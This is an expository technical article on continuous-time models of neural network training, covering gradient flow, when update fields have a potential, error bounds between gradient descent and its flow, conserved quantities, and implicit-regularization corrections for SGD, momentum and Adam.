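# Gradient-flow and ODE models of stochastic gradient training, and training updates that are not the gradient of any function

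## Update rules, continuous flows and gradient fields

Training a neural network means setting its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. A loss function L assigns a single number to each setting θ, the average error of the network over a dataset, and training lowers that number in many small moves. The simplest rule is gradient descent (GD). At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase of the loss, and moves the other way:

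θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The index k counts steps, and the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate.

The full gradient requires a pass over every example in the dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids that cost by drawing a random handful of examples, a minibatch, and using the average gradient over the minibatch, gₖ, in place of the full one:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ

*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) splits gₖ into the full gradient ∇L(θₖ) and a deviation whose mean is zero over the random choice of minibatch. An SGD step is therefore a GD step plus zero-mean noise.

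Both rules produce a sequence of separate points, which is awkward to analyse, so much of the theory of deep learning replaces the sequence with a smooth curve that solves a differential equation. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) lists the exact solutions for deep linear networks (which have layers but no nonlinearity) and the neural tangent kernel (a theory of very wide networks) as two prominent results of this kind. The paper also points out that the curve leaves out the finite step size and the sampling noise.

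### From steps to a flow

The passage from steps to a curve does not depend on there being a loss. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, start from a general rule, which in the present notation reads

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η H(θₖ, Yₖ₊₁)

where Y stands for whatever random data the step uses and H for the move that the rule makes on seeing it. Averaging H over the data, with θ held fixed, gives the update field

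F(θ) = E[H(θ, Y)]

which attaches to every point of parameter space the average direction of the update there. If the data arrive as a correlated stream, as they do in reinforcement learning, the average runs over the stream's long-run distribution. For GD and SGD alike, F = −∇L. Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts predictions of future reward, fits the same template with a different F.

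An update rule's name does not establish whether its field is a gradient field. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) uses the name "SGD" for a broad class of iterations it studies, and warns that an iteration in this class may not be gradient descent on any objective.

Once a rule has an update field, it has a flow, the family of curves whose velocity at each point is the field:

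dθ/dt = F(θ)

The differential equation dθ/dt = F(θ) is called gradient flow when F = −∇L. Euler's method, which solves differential equations numerically, connects the flow to the discrete training steps. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion. Over a short time η, the exact solution moves from θ(t) to approximately θ(t) + ηF(θ(t)). Euler's method uses this approximation as its step, then evaluates F again at the new point. When F = −∇L, this step is exactly the GD update, and step k corresponds to time t = kη on the curve.

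The error arises because the field changes along each straight segment, while the step uses only its value at the start. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites the classical result that, under mild smoothness assumptions, this error is of order η. For example, the one-parameter loss L(θ) = θ²/2 has gradient θ. Starting from θ = 1, gradient flow gives θ(t) = e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.3679 at time 1. GD multiplies θ by 1 − η at each step. With η = 0.1, it reaches time 1 after ten steps at θ = 0.3487, an error of 0.019. With η = 0.01, it takes a hundred steps and ends at 0.3660, an error of 0.0019, about ten times smaller. On the loss of a real network, the constant in front of η can be very large because it depends on the curvature along the path.

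### When a field is a gradient

Every differentiable loss has a gradient field, but most fields on a space of two or more dimensions are not the gradient of any function. A field F is called conservative if F = ∇f for some function f, its potential. For GD the potential is −L, and the sign is a matter of convention. The term comes from mechanics, where such force fields conserve energy. It does not mean that training conserves a quantity, and the loss changes along gradient flow.

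Equivalently, a field F is conservative if it does zero work around every closed loop. The work F does along a path is the integral of F · dθ, which adds up the component of F along the direction of travel. If F = ∇f, the chain rule turns this integral into f(end) − f(start), which is zero around a closed loop because the two ends coincide. Conversely, if the work around every closed loop is zero, then any two paths between the same endpoints do the same work, and the work done from a fixed starting point to θ defines a function of θ whose gradient is F. A single loop with non-zero work therefore shows that F is not the gradient of any function.

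Checking every loop is impossible, but a smooth field F can be tested point by point using its Jacobian J. The entry of J in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which component i changes as coordinate j changes. On a region without holes, F is conservative exactly when J is symmetric at every point.

One direction of the proof takes a line. If F = ∇f, then J is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. For the other direction, *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) writes down the potential explicitly:

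f(θ) = ∫₀¹ F(sθ) · θ ds

This is the work done by F along the straight line from the origin to θ. Its derivative with respect to θᵢ is the integral of Fᵢ(sθ) + s Σⱼ θⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ over s from 0 to 1, with the partial derivatives evaluated at sθ. If J is symmetric, ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ = ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ, so the integrand is the derivative of sFᵢ(sθ) with respect to s. The integral is then Fᵢ(θ), as required.

The region can't have holes because the line from the origin has to stay inside it. On the plane with the origin removed, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere, but its line integral around the unit circle is 2π, so it is not the gradient of any function. A network's parameters usually range over a whole Euclidean space, which has no holes, so this exception seldom matters in practice.

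A more serious problem is that many networks are not smooth. They use the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero and no derivative there to put in a Jacobian. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) therefore return to the loop definition. They let the field take a set of values at each point and require the work around every loop to be zero whichever values are chosen. They prove that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in practice, produces such fields, and that these fields equal the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. Kinks alone therefore do not make ordinary training non-conservative.

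A field on the plane, with two constants a and b, shows the test at work:

F(x, y) = (−ax − by, bx − ay)

Its Jacobian has −a in both diagonal entries, −b in the upper right and b in the lower left. The matrix is symmetric only if b = −b, so only when b = 0. In that case F is minus the gradient of (a/2)(x² + y²), and for positive a the flow is ordinary gradient flow on a bowl. The loop definition gives the same result. On the unit circle, the terms in a cancel and the component of F along the direction of travel is b at every point, so the work around the circle is 2πb. The field is the sum of a radial pull of strength a and a rotation of strength b, and only the pull has a potential. The symmetry test also works for linear fields in any dimension. Charles and Rush (2021), in *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, note that a field Ax + c, with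 A a matrix and c a constant vector, is conservative if and only if A is symmetric.

In one dimension, every continuous field is the gradient of a function. A one-by-one matrix is always symmetric, and the field's potential is its antiderivative, as Rauch observes in *Gradient Systems*. The smallest counterexample has two parameters, so intuition built on a single parameter is a poor guide here.

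Composing gradient maps can produce a map that is not the gradient of any function. Charles and Rush take f(x, y) = x²y, whose gradient is (2xy, x²), and apply the gradient map twice, which gives (4x³y, 4x²y²). The derivative of the first component in y is 4x³ and that of the second in x is 8xy². These are not equal in general, so the composed map is not a gradient. Real training procedures also compose gradient maps, as in the example below.

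### What the descent identity rules out

The reason to care about a potential is a one-line calculation. Along gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = ∇L · (−∇L) = −‖∇L‖²

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it stops falling only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. This holds for any smooth loss, convex or not.

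Gradient flow therefore cannot return to a point it has left, so it cannot cycle. Returning would require L to regain its earlier value, but L strictly decreases whenever the path is moving. Durey (2020), in *On the existence of limit cycles*, states that cycles are impossible in any system with a continuously differentiable potential.

The identity also constrains where a path can end. EPFL's lecture notes *Global Dynamics of Gradient Systems* (2022) prove that if a trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point, that point is a critical point. If the critical points are isolated from one another, the trajectory converges to one of them. Without isolation it may not converge, although Rauch remarks that examples are challenging to find. This exception matters for neural networks, whose critical points are often not isolated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains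 that a network with far more parameters than training examples may have a high-dimensional set of parameter settings that all fit the data perfectly. Convergence does not require isolation if the loss is real analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. In that case, the EPFL notes show that every bounded trajectory converges to a single limit, by a 1960 theorem of Łojasiewicz. That limit may still be a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

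Descending a function is a weaker property than being a gradient. Along the flow of an update field F, a function E changes at the rate dE/dt = ∇E · F, so it falls wherever F makes an obtuse angle with ∇E. Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026), in *Give Me a Brake!*, give an example from image generation, where the field moves an image instead of a set of parameters but the same algebra applies. Their sampler follows −m∇E, where E is an energy and m is a positive factor that varies from place to place. The Jacobian of that field is in general not symmetric, so no potential exists, yet dE/dt = −m‖∇E‖², which is never positive. Querol and colleagues note that an asymmetric Jacobian proves that a field is not the gradient of an energy, but leaves open whether the field descends one. Similarly, the squared distance to the origin shrinks along the flow of the planar field above for any positive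 a, whatever the value of b.

A function that never increases along a flow is a Lyapunov function. Durey's notes show that a Lyapunov function rules out cycles, as a potential does, if it strictly decreases everywhere except at a single equilibrium. A flow that fails the symmetry test therefore lacks one guarantee of descent, but another function may still decrease along it.

### Tracking and descent are separate questions

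We can ask whether the differential equation for a training rule describes the actual run, with its finite and noisy steps, and whether the vector field in that equation descends any function. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other.

An ODE can describe a training run well even when the run does not descend any function. Federated averaging, a method for training one model on data that stay on many separate devices, can produce such runs. A server sends out the model, each device (a client) takes several GD steps on its own loss, and the server moves its model towards the average of the results. With one local step per round, this is plain GD on the average loss. With more, each client's contribution is a GD map composed with itself, and the symmetry can break as in the x²y example. Charles and Rush construct an example with two clients, two parameters and no randomness in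 which the server's model travels round a closed loop from a whole region of starting points. No function can fall steadily along such a path, because the path keeps returning to the same points. The looping occurs when the server's step is small enough, which is when the flow describes the run most accurately. Because the example was specially constructed, it is little evidence of how often deployed systems circle. Charles and Rush also show that for quadratic client losses, among others, federated averaging is gradient descent on a surrogate loss.

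Current methods deliberately use non-conservative fields. In *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) train image generators with a rule that treats part of the loss expression as a constant during differentiation. The resulting update is not the gradient of any single function. They prove that it has the same stationary points as the loss they wanted to minimise but cannot compute, although this does not by itself guarantee that a run reaches them. They also show that having a potential does not in itself make an update better. In a small example with a related method, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. When part of the expression is held constant, the update field has no potential and vanishes only at the correct values. Differentiating the whole expression gives a true gradient, but its flow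 settles at a standard deviation of about 0.41.

In the opposite case, the update follows a true gradient, but its steps are too large for gradient flow to describe them well. On a loss L(θ) = λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, GD multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at every step, while gradient flow shrinks θ smoothly towards zero and never crosses it. At ηλ = 1.5 the factor is −0.5, so GD crosses the minimum at every step but still converges. At ηλ = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, so GD diverges while the flow still converges. The descent identity still holds for the flow, but it is no longer informative about the GD run.

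Finite steps have their own version of the identity, with a condition attached. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, exceeds β, then the standard smoothness bound that Zhao presents gives, for a GD step,

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇L(θₖ)‖²

The first part of the subtracted term is the decrease that the flow predicts over a time η, and the correction ηβ/2 accounts for the curvature of the loss along the step. The bound guarantees descent only when η is below 2/β. *Stochastic learning flow* reports that in networks trained with GD, the product of η and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is typically close to 2, which is near this limit and far from the regime in which gradient flow applies.

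## How closely gradient descent follows gradient flow

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) has no sampling noise, so it differs from gradient flow only because of the size of its steps. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, k steps of GD with step size η multiply the distance to the minimum by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, while gradient flow over the same time, kη, multiplies it by exp(−ηλk). Both factors depend on the step size and curvature only through their product, so whether a step is small or large depends on the curvature.

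In the earlier example with ηλ = 0.1, the gap between GD and the flow is close to its maximum after ten steps (0.349 for GD, 0.368 for the flow), and by step 100 both factors are below 0.0001. With ηλ = 1.5, GD overshoots the minimum but still converges, and its factor after one step is −0.5, compared with 0.223 for the flow.

Negative curvature makes tracking worse, even with small steps. On the loss −μθ²/2, GD and the flow both move away from the maximum at θ = 0. Each GD step multiplies θ by 1 + ημ, while the flow multiplies it by exp(ημ) over the same time. With ημ = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1, GD reaches 2.59 after ten steps and the flow reaches 2.72. After a hundred steps, GD is at about 13,800 and the flow is at about 22,000.

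Curvature can also change along the path. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies GD on the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at 1 and −1. It shows that if x² exceeds 1 + 1/η at the start, the first step crosses zero and the run may settle in the opposite minimum. For example, with η = 0.5 and a start at x = 2, the gradient is x(x² − 1) = 6, so the first step lands exactly on −1 and GD stays there, while the flow descends from 2 to 1. At either minimum ηλ is 1, small enough for GD to converge locally, but at the starting point it is 5.5.

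### How the error builds up

Elkabetz and Cohen turn these observations into a theorem by applying a classical error bound for Euler's method. They first bound the error within a single step, treating GD as a continuous path of straight lines between successive points. Along each line the velocity stays at −∇L(θₖ), while the flow's velocity would change with position. If the gradient's norm is at most γ near the flow's path, and every Hessian eigenvalue there is at most β in absolute value, then GD moves at most ηγ in one step and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. GD's velocity therefore differs from the flow's velocity at the same point by at most βγη.

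Earlier errors then grow or shrink. Two nearby solutions of gradient flow separate fastest when the displacement between them lies along the direction of most negative curvature. Let m be a number such that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue near the path is never below −m. The distance D between GD and the flow then satisfies

dD/dt ≤ mD + βγη

If both start from the same point, solving this inequality gives

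D(t) ≤ βγη (exp(mt) − 1)/m

When m = 0, the right-hand side becomes βγηt. When m is negative, meaning the curvature is positive in every direction, the right-hand side never exceeds βγη/|m|. Requiring D to stay below a tolerance ε up to time T gives a sufficient condition on the step size.

| Loss near the path | Sign of m | Step size that keeps the error below ε up to time T |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | m < 0 | η < ε\|m\| / (βγ) |
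| Convex | m = 0 | η < ε / (βγT) |
| Non-convex | m > 0 | η < εm / (βγ(exp(mT) − 1)) |

In the strongly convex case, the bound does not depend on T, so one step size works for a run of any length. In the convex case, doubling the time halves the permitted step. In the non-convex case with m = 1, going from T = 10 to T = 20 shrinks the permitted step by a factor of about 22,000. Because m appears in the exponent while β and γ only multiply the bound, the most negative eigenvalue affects the guarantee far more than the largest one does. Elkabetz and Cohen also construct a non-convex loss on which GD leaves the flow almost at once unless its step is exponentially small, so the exponential cannot be removed for non-convex losses in general.

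The full theorem lets m vary along the path and replaces mT with the integral of m over time, so a short stretch of strongly negative curvature can weaken the guarantee less than a long stretch of mildly negative curvature.

For convex losses, the guarantee can be quite usable. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability for each class. It proves that when η ≤ 1/β, GD started from zero weights and using the exact gradient over the whole data distribution stays within ½βηT of the flow. Convexity ensures that a GD step never pushes two points further apart, so old errors do not grow. Each of the T/η steps adds a new error of at most ½βη², because the gradient has length at most 1 at the start and never gets longer. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the two paths are at most 0.5 apart after 10,000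 steps.

A network with a hidden layer does not have a convex loss, so this proof does not carry over.

### Why the paths of deep networks are "roughly convex"

The non-convex bound is useless for deep networks when taken over the whole parameter space. Elkabetz and Cohen consider networks with homogeneous activations, meaning that scaling an activation's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Examples are rectified linear units and the identity, which gives a linear network. They show that, under mild conditions, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue has no lower limit for such networks with three or more layers, so no finite m works everywhere.

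The three-parameter loss L = ½(uvw − 1)² shows how this happens. It is the loss of a three-layer linear network with one unit per layer, trained to output 1 on the input 1. At (0, 0, c) the loss is ½ for every c, but the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −c. Increasing one weight while the other two stay at zero therefore makes the curvature arbitrarily negative.

Gradient flow from a small starting point never reaches such places. It conserves the differences u² − v² and v² − w², so layers that start at nearly equal sizes stay nearly equal. If all three start at the same small value, they remain equal as they grow towards 1. The smallest eigenvalue is close to zero at the start, never falls below −0.70, and is no longer negative once their shared value passes 0.74.

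The time-varying form of the theorem gives a much tighter bound here. From s = 0.01, the flow takes about 99 units of time to reach 0.74, most of it near the origin, where the curvature is tiny. Integrating the actual curvature along the path shows that the error could grow by a factor of at most about 3,300. Using the worst curvature, −0.70, for the whole time would give a factor of about 10³⁰.

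Elkabetz and Cohen prove a general version for linear networks of depth n. Write W for the product of all the weight matrices and φ(W) for the loss as a function of that product. Up to a term that vanishes as the starting point approaches zero, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue along the flow is no lower than a negative constant times

‖∇φ(W)‖ · ‖W‖^(1 − 2/n)

For n of three or more, the second factor is small at the start because the weights are small, and the first factor goes to zero as the network fits the data. The loss therefore has only moderate negative curvature along the path, and this fades towards convergence, which is what Elkabetz and Cohen mean by "roughly convex". For rectified linear networks, they derive a similar bound inside each region of parameter space where each unit stays either on or off for each training example. They knew of no version of the error theorem that covers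 the kinks between regions, so the argument for these networks is incomplete.

Even for linear networks, the resulting guarantee requires a step size far smaller than those used in practice. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that, for linear networks with a single output and suitably normalised data, GD from a small, random, balanced starting point reaches the global minimum with probability one if the step size satisfies an explicit bound. For three layers, that bound is less than 10⁻²⁰.

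### What training runs show

Elkabetz and Cohen trained two networks, one linear and one with rectified linear units, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs. Training used the full dataset, the cross-entropy loss, initial weights near zero and a step size of 0.001. They then repeated each run with the step size divided by 2, 5, 10 and 20, and compared the runs at equal times. For example, they compared every tenth iterate of the run at 0.0001 with every iterate of the run at 0.001.

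The loss curves barely changed. The runs were close together in parameter space compared with how far each had moved from its starting point, and convolutional networks gave similar results. This is good evidence that shrinking the step further would change little, though it compares GD runs with each other and not with an accurate solution of the flow. The step was also small enough that GD would become unstable only if the sharpness reached 2/η = 2,000.

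*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) compares GD with gradient flow directly. One run trains a vision transformer, an image classifier, on part of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, with a step size η of 0.01. The sharpness rises during training, and GD stays close to the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, here 200, at around step 2,900. GD then takes a different path, and the distance between the two grows large.

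Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not explain the good fit before that point. They call the existing exponential bounds overly conservative and cite Elkabetz and Cohen's as the example. At η = 0.01, 29 units of time have passed by step 2,900. If the smallest eigenvalue had stayed at −1 throughout, the bound would allow an early error to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹².

The bound is loose partly because its derivation treats every error as if it always lay along the direction of most negative curvature. In a space with very many dimensions, most of an error could lie in directions where the flow shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. This explains how the bound could be loose, but it doesn't predict how closely a given network's training run will follow the flow, and nobody seems to have a theory that does.

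### Conserved quantities as a diagnostic

Solving the flow accurately for a real network takes a lot of computation. If the flow conserves a quantity that can be computed from the parameters, tracking that quantity during training is a less demanding test, because any change in it must come from something the flow leaves out.

The simplest example is a two-layer version of the loss above, L = ½(uv − 1)². Write r = uv − 1 for the error of the network's output. The gradient is (rv, ru), so under gradient flow

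d(u² − v²)/dt = −2uvr + 2uvr = 0

The flow therefore moves along a hyperbola on which u² − v² is constant. This follows from a symmetry of the loss, which depends only on the product uv and so doesn't change when u is multiplied by a constant and v is divided by it.

A GD step replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. On squaring and subtracting, the terms of order η cancel again, but the terms of order η² do not:

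uₖ₊₁² − vₖ₊₁² = (1 − η²r²)(uₖ² − vₖ²)

Each step moves along the tangent to the hyperbola at the step's starting point, so it ends slightly off the curve. The imbalance between the two layers shrinks whenever r is nonzero and η|r| is below √2.

Starting from u = 2 and v = 0 with η = 0.1, training reduces the imbalance from 4 to 3.94, or by about 1.5%. With η = 0.01, the reduction is about 0.1%. The change per step is of order η², but covering the same time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total change is of order η. If r keeps oscillating instead of decaying to zero, the imbalance keeps shrinking. At η = 0.9, fifty steps with |r| = 0.2 would remove about four fifths of it.

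If u² − v² changes, GD has left the flow's path, but GD may be far from the flow even when u² − v² stays constant. For example, a run that starts with u = v keeps u² − v² at exactly zero, even when its steps are so large that it oscillates or diverges.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, ran this example from three random starting points, with step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96. An accurate solution of gradient flow preserved u² − v² up to numerical error. GD changed it by an amount comparable to its initial size, even after they averaged neighbouring iterates to remove the oscillation. At a solution uv = 1, the sharpness is the square root of (u² − v²)² + 4, and GD can settle there only if the sharpness is at most 2/η. For η = 0.9, the final imbalance |u² − v²| can therefore be at most 0.97, and all three runs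 ended at the limit for their step sizes. In Hofmann's two-factor model, oscillation also moves the parameters towards flatter and more balanced solutions.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found the same breakdown in two slightly larger models, where GD did not conserve the quantities that gradient flow kept constant. The first model factorises a 3 × 3 matrix and has three independent conserved quantities. The second is a rectified linear network with three hidden units. It has one conserved quantity per unit, which is the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights.

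In deeper rectified linear networks without bias terms, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared sizes of the weight matrices in adjacent layers. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, shows that a GD step changes this difference by exactly η² times the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers' gradients. The change can be positive or negative, so the steady shrinking in the two-parameter example does not hold for networks in general.

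Medeiros found that the total change over training grows as the step size η to a power between about 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the architecture, loss and width. Simple counting gives a range of 1 to 2. Over a fixed number of steps, too few for the run to converge, the changes add up to order η². Once the run has converged, the total is of order η, as in the two-parameter example. A real network has some directions that converge quickly and others that hardly move, so an intermediate power is plausible. The experiments used small networks on a consumer processor, and the power law fitted wider networks less well, so the exact exponents are not very reliable.

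*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin et al., 2020) studies the largest networks in this line of work and derives equations for how such combinations of parameters change during realistic training. Some of the combinations arise from batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's output to a standard range, so the loss doesn't depend on the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to that vector, and gradient flow keeps the vector's length constant. Each plain GD step, however, increases its squared length by η² times the squared length of the gradient, by Pythagoras' theorem.

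Kunin and colleagues checked their equations' predictions against experiments on large networks. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, trained with batch normalisation on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the equations cover 12,751 separate combinations of parameters. The predictions agreed with the experiments, but the equations also include momentum, weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and minibatch noise. The agreement therefore supports the whole model of training and does not isolate the effect of finite steps.

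## Corrected flows that account for a finite step

Gradient flow does not contain the step size η, so it cannot explain the drift in u² − v² or anything else that depends on η. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, finds a differential equation that includes η and that the discrete steps follow more closely, whereas ordinary error analysis measures how far the steps stray from the solution of the original equation.

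### The first correction

The method starts from a modified flow, whose velocity is the update field plus unknown corrections in powers of the step size:

dθ/dt = F(θ) + ηF₁(θ) + η²F₂(θ) + …

The corrections should make the solution pass through the training iterates, so that θ(kη) = θₖ. To find F₁, expand the solution over one step. The velocity at the start is F + ηF₁. The acceleration is JF to leading order, because the field changes at a rate of J times the velocity. A Taylor expansion then gives

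θ(η) = θ + ηF + η²(F₁ + ½JF) + terms of order η³

The training step is exactly θ + ηF, so the bracket has to vanish. This gives F₁ = −½JF, and the corrected flow is

dθ/dt = F − (η/2)JF

The correction accounts for the average change in the field over a step, about half of ηJF, which Euler's method ignores.

In the earlier example with loss θ²/2 and η = 0.1, the corrected flow is dθ/dt = −1.05θ. It reaches 0.3499 at time 1, which reduces the error from 0.019 to 0.0013. In general, the correction reduces the error of a single step from order η² to order η³, and the error over a fixed training time from order η to order η².

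### A penalty on steep regions

For GD, F = −∇L and J = −H, so the correction is −(η/2)H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this correction is itself a gradient, and the corrected flow is gradient flow on a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this result for neural network training in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. A regularizer is a term added to a loss to favour some solutions over others. They call the effect implicit because the finite step produces the term without anyone adding it.

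The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of L is still a minimum of the modified loss. The penalty therefore does not help GD escape from a poor local minimum. When the minima form a continuous set, it can still change which minimum GD reaches by changing the path.

The two-layer example L = ½(uv − 1)² shows this. With r = uv − 1 as before, the squared gradient is r²(u² + v²), so the modified loss is L times 1 + (η/2)(u² + v²). The extra factor favours solutions of uv = 1 with small weights. The corrected flow shrinks u² − v² at the rate ηr². This matches GD's factor of 1 − η²r² per step to leading order, so the first correction accounts for the drift that gradient flow misses.

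Barrett and Dherin tested the idea on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared the networks at the point of highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients, lay in flatter regions of the loss and had higher test accuracy, as the penalty would suggest. Larger networks also had smaller gradients, but this was measured as the squared gradient divided by the number of parameters, and the division alone could explain the decrease. The results are consistent with the theory but do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because changing the step size also changes every other finite-step effect.

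### Minibatches, averaged over their order

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD. They split the dataset into m fixed batches and use each once per epoch, as is common in practice. Write Lⱼ for the loss on batch j and Hⱼ for its Hessian. After one epoch, the parameters are at

θ − mη∇L + η² Σⱼ Σᵢ Hⱼ∇Lᵢ + terms of order (mη)³

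where i runs over the batches that came before j. The double sum is there because the earlier batches have already moved the parameters when batch j arrives. The term of order η is the same for every ordering of the batches, so at that order a full epoch has no noise at all.

The double sum does depend on the ordering. Averaged over all orderings, each batch comes before any other half of the time, so the sum becomes ½(m²H∇L − Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ). Gradient flow over a time mη already produces the first part. The second part has to come from a correction, and matching it gives the modified loss

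L + (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖∇Lⱼ‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖∇Lⱼ − ∇L‖²

The last term penalises differences between the batch gradients. It can be nonzero at a minimum of L, so SGD's penalty, unlike GD's, can move the minima. If the network fits every example perfectly, the term is zero there because all the batch gradients are zero. For small batches drawn at random, the term is proportional to η divided by the batch size, which fits the common observation that different batch sizes give similar test accuracy when this ratio is fixed.

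The result describes the average over orderings, not a single run, and it requires mη to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, which used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, the best step size was 2⁻⁶, so mη was about 24.

That experiment trained a small Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, for 6,400 epochs without momentum. On the original loss, the best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. Further runs kept the step size at 2⁻⁹ and added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable coefficient λ in place of η. This raised test accuracy, and the best λ was 2⁻⁶, the same value as the best step size for test accuracy on the original loss. With the penalty included, a step size of 2⁻⁸ was best for both training and test accuracy.

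This support is uncertain because an explicit penalty also changes when GD becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues point out that adding (τ/4)‖∇L‖² to a quadratic loss of curvature λ changes the factor per GD step from 1 − ηλ to 1 − ηλ − ½ητλ², so GD diverges at a lower curvature. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit falls from 200 to 78, and when they trained a convolutional network with these values, its sharpness levelled off at about 78. A benefit from the penalty could therefore come from the lower limit on sharpness. At the settings that Smith and colleagues used, the limit for full-batch training would fall from 1,024 to about 304. The same doubt applies to Barrett and Dherin's finding that an explicit penalty raised a network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%.

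A second experiment by Smith and colleagues avoids this problem because it adds no penalty. They replaced each SGD step with n smaller steps on the same batch, with sizes summing to η. This leaves training, including its noise, unchanged to first order, but divides the implicit penalty by n. On a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, even though the n = 16 run made 16 times as many updates. This is good evidence that finite steps help generalization here, and it counts against explanations based only on the strength of the noise in an SDE model. It does not show that the first correction is responsible, because higher-order effects also change with n.

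### Momentum and Adam

Heavy-ball momentum adds to each GD step a fraction μ of the previous move:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + μ(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

Each step now depends on the whole history, so matching one step in isolation no longer works. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, follow the accumulated error across steps instead, and obtain corrections to any order. After the first few steps, the flow with one correction is gradient flow, sped up by a factor of 1/(1 − μ), on the loss

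L + η(1 + μ)/(4(1 − μ)²) ‖∇L‖²

With μ = 0.9, the penalty is 190 times that of plain GD with the same η, partly because momentum makes the effective step ten times larger. The penalty is still 19 times that of plain GD at that larger step. An effect negligible for plain GD could therefore matter with momentum, which Cohen and colleagues also consider plausible.

For Adam, the penalty can change sign. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter. Let μ and ν be the fractions of the two averages that it retains at each step. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, show that while gradients are not tiny, the first correction replaces L in the numerator with

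L + (η/2) [(1 + μ)/(1 − μ) − (1 + ν)/(1 − ν)] ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. With the usual settings μ = 0.9 and ν = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980, so the correction works against reducing the gradient. Cattaneo and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier with full-batch Adam and found that generalization was worse where the predicted effect was stronger. They suggest this as one reason why Adam sometimes generalizes worse than SGD. However, at a step size of 0.001 the coefficient is −0.99, which is hardly a small correction, so the terms left out of the formula may matter too.

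### Where the potential is lost

So far the corrected flow for GD has been a gradient flow. Matching the terms of order η³ gives the next correction,

F₂ = (1/12)(F″(F, F) + 4JJF)

where F″(F, F) is the second derivative of the field, applied twice to the field itself. For GD this becomes

F₂ = −(1/12)(T + 4H²∇L)

where T is the vector obtained by applying the third derivatives of L twice to ∇L. The natural candidate for a potential is ∇L · H∇L, whose gradient is T + 2H²∇L. The coefficients do not match, and a multiple of H²∇L is left over.

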